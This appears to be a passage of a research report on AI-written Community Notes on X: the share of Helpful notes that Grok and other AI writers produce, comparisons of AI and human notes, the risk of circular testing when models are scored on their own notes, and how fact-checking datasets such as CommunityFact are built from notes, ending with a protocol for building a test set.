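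Between 2 and 29 June 2026, 682,889 posts entered the XXL feed. The Notable Post Model passed 116,649 of them, the Grok models drafted notes on 76,787, and the filters let through notes on 8,981. Of these posts, 946 got a Helpful note.

### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help to revise. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok reads the post, the comments and any existing notes, and writes a draft. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. Grok readily replaces a draft that has Not Helpful status, but rewrites a Helpful one only for a strong reason, such as an error.

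*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 versions of the notes that Grok wrote on 10,600 posts up to 5 May 2026. Of the suggestions from contributors, 40.1% challenged a claim, 21.4% were about whether the post needed a note, and 15.7% asked for more context. Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources but only 1.2% of the suggestions that expressed personal values. The study measured adoption by having another Grok model compare the versions.

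The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, so the feedback seems to help. Yet only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes had Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes that AI programs wrote alone and 9.0% of notes that people wrote alone. If the 1.8% counts every version, at most about 3% of the posts got a Helpful note this way. The main obstacle is a shortage of raters. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each version is a new note with its own ID, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

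About three-quarters of the posts with Collaborative Notes had no other kind of note, so these notes reach posts that other writers skip. They have produced few labels for those posts so far. A researcher who counts rows in the notes file will count some corrections several times.

### How fast the mix changed

At first, AI systems wrote a small share of the notes. A November 2025 count reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes displayed each day. Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) reported that one of them, Zesty Walnut Grackle, had written 1,143 notes since the start of September and was already the most prolific contributor, human or AI.

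*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the US think tank R Street Institute, counted 31,464 notes by AI writers among 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI writers' monthly share rose from 0.2% to 12.7%. By May, eight AI accounts were writing half of all displayed notes, according to the news site Indicator.

| Period | AI writers included | Share of all notes | Share of Helpful notes | Source |
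|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All admitted programs | 7.4% | 13.9% | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight accounts | – | 50.3% | Indicator |
| One week in mid-May 2026 | All admitted programs and Collaborative Notes | – | 53.6% | *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* |
| 2 to 29 June 2026 | The Community Writer alone | 41% | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

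In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in October, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies election rumours and runs her own AI writer, found that X itself operates the six AI accounts that dominate the system. One company therefore now supplies the posts, writes about half of the Helpful notes and runs the scoring program. Indicator, by contrast, described the people behind the AI writers as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

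AI writers also tick different boxes from human writers when giving reasons for a note. In Purnell's data, AI writers ticked "manipulated media" on 39.4% of their notes and human writers on 13.3%. For missing context the shares were 80.3% and 59.5%, and for satire 2.8% and 8.6%. Someone who charts these reasons over time could mistake the shift to AI writers for a change in misinformation. The AI writers marked the post as misleading in every note. Purnell thinks the interface allows nothing else, but X's documentation lists "not misleading" as a valid choice.

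### Whether AI writers cure the shortage and the delay

Miller and colleagues found that the number of notes that become Helpful each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Some of that growth may come from the Gaussian scorer, which needs fewer ratings. But AI writers clearly extend coverage, since 42% of posts with a Helpful note in June 2026 had notes only from AI writers. Human writers also kept writing notes, at least at first. Purnell found that they wrote roughly 60,000 to 70,000 in every full month from September to February.

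The gain is small compared with the number of posts that people question. In June the Community Writer submitted notes on about 37,600 posts from the four feeds. Depending on the feed, 7.9% to 10.5% of these posts got a Helpful note, about 3,500 in all. Since about 683,000 posts entered the XXL feed in those weeks, the program earned a Helpful note on roughly one questioned post in 200. Many of the other questioned posts were probably accurate, and other writers covered some of the rest.

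The new labels also go mostly to posts that raters were already likely to agree on, because the Notable Post Model selects such posts. They do little for claims that divide raters. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. DiResta reported that month in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote 50 notes against it and X displayed none. An AI system that wrote notes faster would probably not have changed this.

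Ratings remain scarce. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which Miller and colleagues treat as the practical minimum for Helpful status. The Community Writer accounts for 52% of Helpful notes but 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes weak notes early. This saves ratings but does not add raters.

AI writers have shortened the wait for a note more than the wait for a decision. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Purnell, whose data end before the program grew so large, found a median of 6.0 hours from note to decision for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Posts reach the XXL feed at a median age of about three hours, so a typical decision would come roughly nine hours after the post. That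 is about half the wait Wu and colleagues found for health posts, but the average post already has more than half of its reposts by then.

Finding evidence can take longer than writing the note. DiResta's program must link to a source, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors. An election official may also explain an incident on Facebook, where people can read the explanation but the program cannot. The program then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the explanation elsewhere.

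Many users ask a chatbot to check a post instead of waiting for a note. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that people tagged Grok in 447,083 posts to ask for a fact-check between March and September 2025, and estimates that users made almost 1.4 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity in all. The chatbots answer within seconds, without a vote. This does not prove that they are replacing notes, because users also request notes in large numbers. A question to Grok can now put a post in the XXL feed, which links the two systems.

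### A field test of AI-written notes

Purnell found that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes became Helpful. This gap overstates the AI advantage, because 17.6% of the human notes called the post "not misleading" and could never be displayed. Without those notes, the human rate is about 10.8%. AI and human writers also chose different posts, and the AI writers may have deleted some notes that did not become Helpful.

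*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* removes part of this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Two MIT researchers ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

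On these posts, 18.02% of the human notes reached Helpful status, compared with 13.07% of the AI notes. But the program had to wait for users to flag a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. X's scoring favours notes with more ratings, so the raw rates are weak evidence of quality.

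The researchers therefore compared individual ratings, counting "Not Helpful" as 0 and "Helpful" as 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. This modest advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

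The two kinds of note cite different evidence:

| Site | AI notes citing it | Human notes citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia (English) | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Sources in AI notes had a higher average Media Bias/Fact Check score for factual reporting than sources in human notes (3.48 vs. 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5). However, Media Bias/Fact Check rated only 38.4% of the links in human notes and 57.9% of those in AI notes, and many of the unrated links went to social media. A set of AI-written notes would give researchers more links to stable pages, but also more links to professional fact-checks that reveal the answer.

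Raters who criticized a note ticked "not needed" more often for AI notes (36.6%) than for human ones (25.7%). The program often took jokes, satire or opinions literally. Purnell found the same pattern across all AI writers, so raters are more likely to think that no reader would have misunderstood a post if its note was written by AI.

### When a model helps to write its own test

Grok models wrote about half of the notes displayed in June 2026. If a researcher used those notes to test Grok, the test would partly measure whether Grok's answers match its own notes.

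AI-written notes can distort a comparison between systems even if every note is correct. For example, a test might contain 1,000 misleading posts with Helpful notes, half written by Grok and half by people, and compare Grok with a rival when each recognises 90% of misleading posts in general. On the human half, both score 450 out of 500. Grok's half contains only posts that Grok recognised as misleading, so Grok may score close to 500 there. If the rival's failures are unrelated to Grok's, it scores 450 again. Grok would then get about 95% overall and the rival 90%, although they are equally good at recognising misleading posts.

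The advantage also extends to other models from Grok's developer, because they share training data and probably miss many of the same things. Other developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Young's *World's First AI Community Note*, the first AI writer used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether a post needed a note, check that the source supported the note and filter out weak drafts. GPT-5-mini wrote the notes in the MIT test. The problem is especially serious for tests that use a note's text as a reference answer, since a model's new draft will tend to share wording and links with its earlier ones.

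Training AI writers to win raters' approval is a separate problem. X trains CN Grok on what people previously found helpful, uses ClaimOpinion to choose among its drafts, and applies a filter that predicts the raters' verdict. When a person writes one note and raters with different views accept it, their approval is some evidence that the note is accurate. That evidence is weaker when a program has already picked the draft most likely to please them, because neutral wording and a respectable link can also make a mistaken note convincing.

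No published result shows that AI writers have made Helpful notes less accurate. Purnell found that raters ticked "Incorrect" in 31.9% of their "Not Helpful" ratings on AI notes and 31.6% on human notes. But raters can only tick it for errors they notice, and the errors of an AI writer tuned for approval would most likely be ones they miss. Nobody seems to have checked AI-written notes the way the medical reviewers checked human-written notes on vaccines.

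### What human ratings settle

Miller and colleagues reply that the interface changes how notes can be written, but human raters still decide which ones to display. That answers the fear that a model could label posts on its own. Raters do reject bad drafts. Columbia Journalism Review describes two AI notes that did not become public, one from 2025 written as if Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021 and another that called him a private citizen.

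Ratings also make circular testing less severe than it would be if researchers used Grok's raw answers as labels, because a Grok error becomes a label only if raters who usually disagree with each other accept it. This protection can be weaker than it is for human notes, where the writer and raters have their own sources of knowledge. Raters who check a Grok note by asking Grok add no independent judgment.

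Raters see a note only after a model has chosen the post, judged it misleading and approved its own draft, so they cannot restore a false post that the models passed over. The distortion in the example with 1,000 posts would therefore remain even with perfect raters. Ratings also measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true, and AI notes typically have fewer ratings than human ones.

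### Telling AI-written notes apart

The public files let researchers separate most AI-written notes:

- The enrolment file marks the accounts of admitted AI writers with the value `apiEarnedIn` in the field `enrollmentState`. Matching these accounts to the authors in the notes file identifies their notes.
- The field `isCollaborativeNote` in the notes file marks notes that Grok drafted and contributors helped to revise. A researcher who uses only the enrolment file would probably count these as human.
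- The Community Writer's open-source code includes a list of the accounts that X has used for it, so researchers can separate its notes from those of other programs.

These fields do not record which model wrote a note. A researcher testing Claude can remove X's own notes, but can identify Claude-written notes from outside developers only if those developers have published their methods. The dashboard *Helpful Community Notes on X* reports that about 5% of the notes with Helpful status in the status history are missing from the notes files. The Collaborative Notes marker is missing for those notes too.

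Notes without either marker may still be machine-written. A contributor can paste text from a chatbot, and 2.6% of the human notes in the MIT test linked to Grok's account on X. Bots also work outside the official interface, such as Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, which wrote more than 50,000 notes in about a year. Notes from before 2 September 2025 cannot come from the official interface, but they may still contain chatbot text.

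Removing all the marked notes discards many labels and changes which posts remain. In June 2026 it would have removed every displayed note from at least 42% of the posts that had one. The remaining posts would also differ from those of earlier years, because people may not write a note where a good AI note already exists. Keeping both marked and unmarked notes and reporting their scores separately preserves the labels and shows whether a model does better on notes that it or a related model wrote. A higher score on those notes would still need to be compared with unrelated models' scores on the same posts, because AI writers may choose easier posts.

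## How datasets are built from notes, and what their scores show

A displayed note is a short text about a whole post, but a test for fact-checking programs needs separate, labeled claims. To turn notes into claims, builders have to decide which notes to keep and what to do with the rest, and these decisions determine what a score on the test means. *CommunityFact*, published in May 2026, is a good dataset to follow from start to finish because its paper includes the instructions given to the language model that wrote the claims.

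### From notes to claims in CommunityFact

The team took a snapshot with contributions up to 27 March 2026 and kept only notes written in 2025. The last of these locked in mid-January, so their labels were final. The team kept notes with Helpful status, took the most recent one for each post, and dropped notes about images and videos so that a program could check every claim from text alone. It kept the five most common languages (English, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and French), which cover 90.1% of the remaining notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the notes by subject, and the team kept those about politics and finance. After it removed pairs whose post was unavailable or in a different language from the note, 11,545 post-note pairs remained.

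GPT-5.5 then used each pair to write claims that a reader could check without seeing the post or the note. Its instructions were to give full names, dates and places, to use no outside knowledge, and to leave out claims about what a picture shows or whether an account is genuine. Where possible, it was to extract one false claim from the post and one true claim from the note. It then checked its own output in a second pass.

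One example in the instructions is a post claiming that JPMorgan Chase had filed a report on 27 December 2025 disclosing $4.875 billion in unrealized losses on silver. The note said that the bank had made no such filing and that its latest report, from 8 December, did not mention silver. This pair yields two claims. The claim about the 27 December filing is labeled FALSE, and the claim that the 8 December report did not mention silver is labeled TRUE.

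The true claim in this example comes from the correction. In *CommunityFact*, TRUE means that a note asserts or confirms the claim, and 9,970 of the 15,992 claims have that label. This provides true claims even though X displays only notes that call a post misleading, but it doesn't supply any posts that somebody checked and found accurate. A high score on the true claims therefore shows that a program can confirm statements made by careful note writers, but not that it would rate an accurate post as true when other users doubted it.

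The two classes also tend to come from different kinds of writer, so their wording may reveal the label. Corrections often contain phrases such as "did not mention", and a program could learn to associate them with the TRUE label. GPT-5.5 was told to write true and false claims at the same length and level of detail, which should weaken such clues. The best check would be to train a simple classifier on the 12,414 training claims without evidence and measure its accuracy on the test claims. The paper reports results only for models that were not trained on the dataset.

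### The human audit

Auditors on the team compared 361 claims with the posts and notes they came from and found every label consistent with its note. They then checked the facts independently, as of the date attached to each claim, and their verdict matched the label for 90.3% of the claims. Given the sample size, the true rate probably lies between 87% and 93%.

The other 9.7% fall into three groups. In the first, the extracted claim differed from the original. For example, "the highest" became "among the highest", which can be true when the original is false. The second group depended on contested legal or historical questions, such as the status of Kashmir, where the note's writer and the auditor framed the same facts differently. In the third, the note discussed the circumstances around a claim without settling whether it was true, and the label was more definite than the evidence justified.

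Separate paid annotators checked whether labels matched the notes, and a majority judged that they did in 90.9% of 309 cases. The team did not use the annotators' judgments about whether the claims were true, because it considered that task too hard for people without fact-checking experience.

### What the scores mean

The main measure is macro-F1. For one class, such as FALSE, precision is the share of the program's "false" answers that are right, and recall is the share of all false claims that it finds. F1 combines the two:

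$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the true and false classes, so a program cannot score well by ignoring the smaller class. The test set has 2,246 true claims and 1,332 false ones. A program that always answers "true" is right 62.8% of the time, but its F1 is 77.1 for the true class and 0 for the false class, which gives a macro-F1 of 38.6. GPT-5-nano without search or extended reasoning scored about the same, at 38.1.

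| Model | Best score without search | With web search | With search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 54.8 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.0 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 85.8 |

Aya-Expanse-32B scored 69.9, the highest of the seven models tested only without search. Extended reasoning alone did not reliably improve scores. It raised Grok-4.3 from 53.9 to 71.6 but lowered both versions of the open model Qwen3 by about four points. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores reflect early 2026.

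Web search produced the largest consistent gain, since many claims concern events after a model's training or facts it never learned. But the prompt gave each claim's date without telling the model to ignore later pages, so part of the gain may come from finding the answer in those pages.

Label errors also limit the score. If the auditors were right on the 9.7% of claims where they disagreed with the label, a system that judged every claim correctly would score about 90. Grok-4.3 with search is about six points below that and sixteen below 100.

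Giving the models the links from the notes added 2.0 points for Grok-4.3 and 1.5 for GPT-5-nano. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 0.7, which could be due to chance. The gains are small given that the note writers based their corrections on these pages, and the labels come from those corrections. With the links, Grok-4.3 cited fewer pages per claim (13.9 instead of 21.9), and GPT-5-nano cited slightly more. Both cited the same sites as the notes much more often than before, while Gemini did not. The paper concludes that using the sources people chose improved the scores. That fits the results, but three models are too few to rule out that other differences between them explain the pattern.

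Scores for individual languages and subjects are less reliable. Grok-4.3 with search reached 92.5 on Japanese finance and 77.0 on French finance, but those sets contain only 127 and 106 claims.

### What other datasets label and discard

*COMMUNITYNOTES* labels the notes themselves, as does HealthNotes, a smaller dataset built by Wu and colleagues. Three image datasets use notes to find misleading posts: *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025), *XNote* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and CONVEX, from *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026).

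| Dataset | What it labels | What the builders discard | Where the true or negative examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CommunityFact* | Claims, as true or false | Notes without Helpful status, notes on images, other subjects | Statements that notes make or confirm |
| *COMMUNITYNOTES* | Notes, as helpful or not | Undecided notes | Notes with Not Helpful status |
| HealthNotes, by Wu and colleagues | Health notes, as helpful or not | Undecided notes, rejected notes without a valid link, most Helpful notes | Notes with Not Helpful status |
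| XFACTA, by Xiao and colleagues | Posts with images, as real or fake | Posts without clear evidence that they are fake | Posts by CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and the BBC |
| XNote, by Ma and colleagues | Real photos with a misleading text | Manipulated images, posts that reviewers rejected | News articles with photos |
| CONVEX, by Chrysidis and colleagues | Images and videos, as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated | Notes that do not mention an image or video | Images that the builders classed as miscaptioned |

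### Predicting which notes raters accept

The best models in *COMMUNITYNOTES* predict helpfulness with an F1 of about 0.92 after training on the dataset. Without this training, Llama and Mistral scored between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the prompt. About two-thirds of the notes are helpful, so if this F1 refers to the helpful class, a program that calls every note helpful would score about 0.80. The untrained models may therefore have no useful ability to predict which notes are helpful.

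The score of 0.92 applies only to notes on which raters had reached a decision. These lie at the two ends of X's scale, and the notes between them are presumably harder to classify. In Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' data, 94 of every 1,000 notes are Helpful, 35 are Not Helpful and 871 are undecided. If a program got 92% of the decided notes right and called half of the undecided ones helpful, it would label about 525 notes helpful, of which only 86, or one in six, have Helpful status. Some of the others may deserve that status, but the dataset can't be used to tell which.

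The team also split the data at random, not by date. The training and test sets can therefore contain corrections of the same rumour, and the program never has to predict ratings on a later event. Some of its skill transferred to other tasks. On a test of whether evidence is sufficient to judge a claim, models trained on notes scored 0.61 to 0.81, while the same models scored 0.84 to 0.91 when trained for that task. Adding the note-trained models' helpfulness predictions to a program that checks climate claims raised its score by at most 1.8 points.

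HealthNotes is artificially balanced between Helpful and rejected notes. Wu and colleagues had 3,713 decided health notes, 80% of them Helpful. They took the 634 rejected notes with a valid link and an equal number of Helpful ones. The balance makes failures easy to see, but overall scores on the set do not apply to notes as they occur on X.

The team then ran the human-written notes through three checks. They used GPT-4.1 to check whether the linked pages were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully, and a smaller model trained to assess helpfulness for the third check. Of the 634 Helpful notes, 464 (73.2%) passed all three. Of the 170 that failed, 68 had irrelevant sources, 89 misrepresented their sources, and 13 failed only the helpfulness check.

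Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. They used a model to judge whether each note followed from its links. In the study of vaccine notes, medical reviewers instead judged whether the notes were accurate, and found that 97% were entirely so. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because an accurate note can have a poor link. For example, one post falsely claimed that the American Heart Association had warned that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition, and the note on it linked to a general page on heart disease that did not mention vaccines. The model also compared each note with a selected passage from each page, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page. Two experts reviewed the 89 misrepresentations and agreed on their causes, such as a claim that the source does not support or a conclusion that goes further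 than the evidence. The team also had people check how reliable the judging was.

### Real posts from newsrooms

XFACTA contains 1,200 fake posts flagged by BBC-certified journalists or Community Notes, and 1,200 real posts from four large news organisations. Xiao and colleagues gave the two groups the same mix of topics and chose real posts whose images resembled those in the fake ones, but they do not describe matching writing style. A newsroom's post usually reads like a headline, with no spelling mistakes or appeals to share it, so a program could separate the groups by style without checking any facts.

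Search also works better for checking newsroom posts. The team tested GPT-4o on 240 of the posts. Without evidence, it recognised 50.8% of the real posts and 90.8% of the fake ones. When the team gave it web pages found by searching for each post's text, its accuracy rose to 97.5% on real posts and fell to 76.7% on fake ones. Other outlets usually report what a large newsroom reports, so searching turns up support for nearly all of its posts, even though the team excluded the websites it had used to build the dataset. An accurate eyewitness post would have no such coverage.

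XNote's two classes differ more. Ma and colleagues picked misleading posts by the boxes that note writers had ticked, apparently without regard to the notes' status. Five graduate students and two researchers then reviewed 3,574 candidates by hand and kept 1,088. The 1,088 control items are news articles from the public VisualNews collection, not posts on X. Conspiracy narratives make up 21.1% of the misleading items and 0.1% of the controls, while entertainment makes up 8.8% and 30.7%. A reverse image search found matching pages for 89% of the misleading items but only 72% of the controls, so whether an item has matching pages is itself a clue to its label.

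GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.84 on this set without search and 0.79 with it. The drop may mean that the pages it found were distracting, or that its score without search depended partly on the difference between a viral post and a news article, which extra pages would obscure.

### Notes that call an image AI-generated

CONVEX takes both of its test classes from posts with notes, which avoids newsroom material. Chrysidis and colleagues collected about 152,000 pairs of a post and a note that called it misleading, regardless of the note's status. A keyword search and the AI model Gemma 3 sorted the images and videos into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. A manual check of 600 pairs found 87% to 95% agreement, depending on the class. To test image detectors, the team used 10,866 AI-generated images and the same number of miscaptioned ones, which it treated as authentic.

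Every detector became worse at recognising AI-generated images over time. The specialised detector RINE caught 74.7% of those from early 2023 but 39.3% of those from late 2025. The team attributes the decline to better image generators, which is the most likely explanation. But the team did not require raters to accept a note, so a real photograph that a note wrongly calls AI-generated also ends up in the AI class. If such mistakes have become more common, they account for part of the decline. The manual check would catch such an error only if the person checking could see that the note was mistaken.

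Some contributors also cite chatbots as evidence that an image is synthetic, so the labels partly depend on the kind of AI system the benchmark tests. Gemma 3 has a more direct advantage, because it helped assign the classes and a version of it was then tested on them. It recognised 70.2% of the AI-generated images, the highest share of any system. The advantage may be small, because the model had the notes when labelling but only the image when tested. The test is still circular in the same way as testing Grok on Grok's notes.

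Undecided notes, on which raters have reached no consensus, can enter a dataset even when its builders remove notes rated unhelpful. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) cites consensus among raters as a reason to trust Community Notes. Its dataset starts with the decided notes in *COMMUNITYNOTES* and adds posts from X's own files, after removing notes that raters had marked unhelpful. The paper does not mention removing undecided notes from those files. Since the great majority of notes are undecided, most of the added posts may have an undecided note.

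### Notes as reference answers

To compare a program's draft correction with a note that raters accepted, researchers most often count shared words. ROUGE-L, for instance, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines the fraction of the draft and the fraction of the note that this sequence makes up.

In one XNote post, a user asked whether a photo showed a beam of light just before the Hawaii fires of August 2023. According to the note, the photo shows a SpaceX launch from Vandenberg in 2019. If the reference were "The photo shows a 2019 rocket launch from California", a draft that gave the year as 2023 would share eight of the nine words and score 0.89, although the wrong year makes the post more believable. The draft "This picture predates the Hawaii fires by four years" would be correct but score 0.11, because it shares only the word "the".

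The reference note can also be doubtful. A web page that XNote attaches to this post dates the launch to 2018, so a program that relied on that page would lose points. Ma and colleagues found that giving the model Qwen3-VL retrieved pages raised its ROUGE-L only from 0.130 to 0.135. In their worked example, however, retrieval turned a note that denied the man was Syria's president into one that correctly identified the woman beside him as a poet. They conclude that overlap scores cannot measure whether a note is helpful.

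*GitSearch* shows how far such comparisons can diverge from human judgment. The paper tested its program on 488 posts about US politics, each with a Helpful note. An AI judge that scored drafts against the human note rated the program about as helpful as a simpler method that only summarizes existing notes. But when two evaluators compared drafts directly, they preferred the program's notes to the summaries 81% of the time. They also preferred them to the human Helpful notes 69% of the time, mainly because the program gave more context, an improvement that a measure of similarity to the human note cannot reward.

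The 69% figure has its own weaknesses. The two evaluators were researchers, not X raters with opposing views, and each judged a different set of 50 posts, so their rate of agreement is unknown. The program also searched the web months after the events, while the human writers worked soon after the post. An AI judge rated the program's notes higher on posts from May 2025 (3.5 out of 5) than on posts from June to August (3.0 to 3.2), which suggests that older events were easier because more had been written about them.

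The test posts run up to 6 September 2025, and the notes files end a day later. The status of notes from the last two weeks was not yet locked, so some of the notes used as references may since have lost their "helpful" rating on X.

### What X allows

X's developer terms affect which of these datasets other researchers can use. *GitSearch* cites them as the reason for releasing only post and note IDs, along with a program that fetches the texts from X. The public version of XNote does the same, but researchers can get a fuller version if they request access and agree not to use it commercially. Rebuilding a dataset from IDs requires X's paid API and recovers only the posts that still exist.

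*CommunityFact* avoids the problem by releasing rewritten claims with their labels, dates and links, but not the posts. The test stays the same for everyone, and other teams avoid the construction costs, which included about $800 for GPT-5.5. But the rewritten claims lack the jokes, spelling and screenshots of the original posts, so the test no longer measures whether a program can find the claim in a post.

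In June 2025, X added a separate clause to its developer agreement that forbids using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. The clause seems to cover fine-tuning a general language model on the text of posts, but not training a small classifier for one task. Researchers who plan to do either should check the current agreement, because X changes its terms from time to time.

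### A protocol for building a test set

The steps below build a test set of English posts from September 2026 for programs that judge whether a post is true. The numbers are based on the rates Wack and Warren found, assuming those rates still hold.

1. Choose the posts before looking at the notes. Collect 30,000 posts that users asked Grok to check during September, and save their text and images immediately. X should display a note on about 1,000 of them.
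2. Set a deadline for notes and wait for the lock. If the deadline is 14 days after the post, the last eligible note arrives on 14 October and locks on 28 October, and the public files include its final status from 30 October. Download every file from the release of 1 November and keep a copy.
3. Use the status history to separate notes that stayed Helpful from those that lost the status. Put posts whose only displayed notes were withdrawn in a group of their own, and do not count them as true or false.
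4. Leave posts with only undecided notes unlabelled. Treat posts with only rejected notes the same way, because raters often reject a note for being unnecessary.
5. Find accurate posts in the same collection. Draw 1,200 posts at random from those without a displayed note, and have three fact-checkers judge each one as true, false, mixed or impossible to settle. About 40% should be true, which gives nearly 500 accurate posts from the same kind of account as the false ones. Keep the false posts that this turns up as a separate group, to see whether a program does worse on falsehoods that have no displayed note.
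6. Extract the claims from the posts and use the notes only to label them. If true claims come from the notes, a program can learn to recognise a correction by its wording. Drop a claim if the note adds context without contradicting it, unless the fact-checkers judge it separately.
7. Split the data by time. Use posts from the first three weeks for development and those from the last week for testing, and remove from the test any claim that already appeared in the earlier weeks.
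8. Limit each program's search to pages that existed when the post appeared. Block copies of Community Notes and fact-checks of the same claim. Mark the claims that nobody could have settled at that time, and accept "not enough evidence" as the right answer for them.
9. Mark the notes that AI programs wrote, using the enrolment file and the field for Collaborative Notes, and report scores on them separately. If X's own program still writes about half of the Helpful notes, this group will be large.
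10. Run two simple programs as a comparison. One gives the same answer to every claim, and the other is a small classifier that sees only the claim's wording. If the second scores nearly as well as a program that searches the web, the labels are leaking through the wording.
11. Have people audit 400 random claims. They should judge whether the note addresses the claim, whether the label follows from the note, and whether the claim is true according to independent evidence. If the labels match the independent verdicts on 90% of the claims, the margin of error is about three points either way. Publish that figure next to every score.
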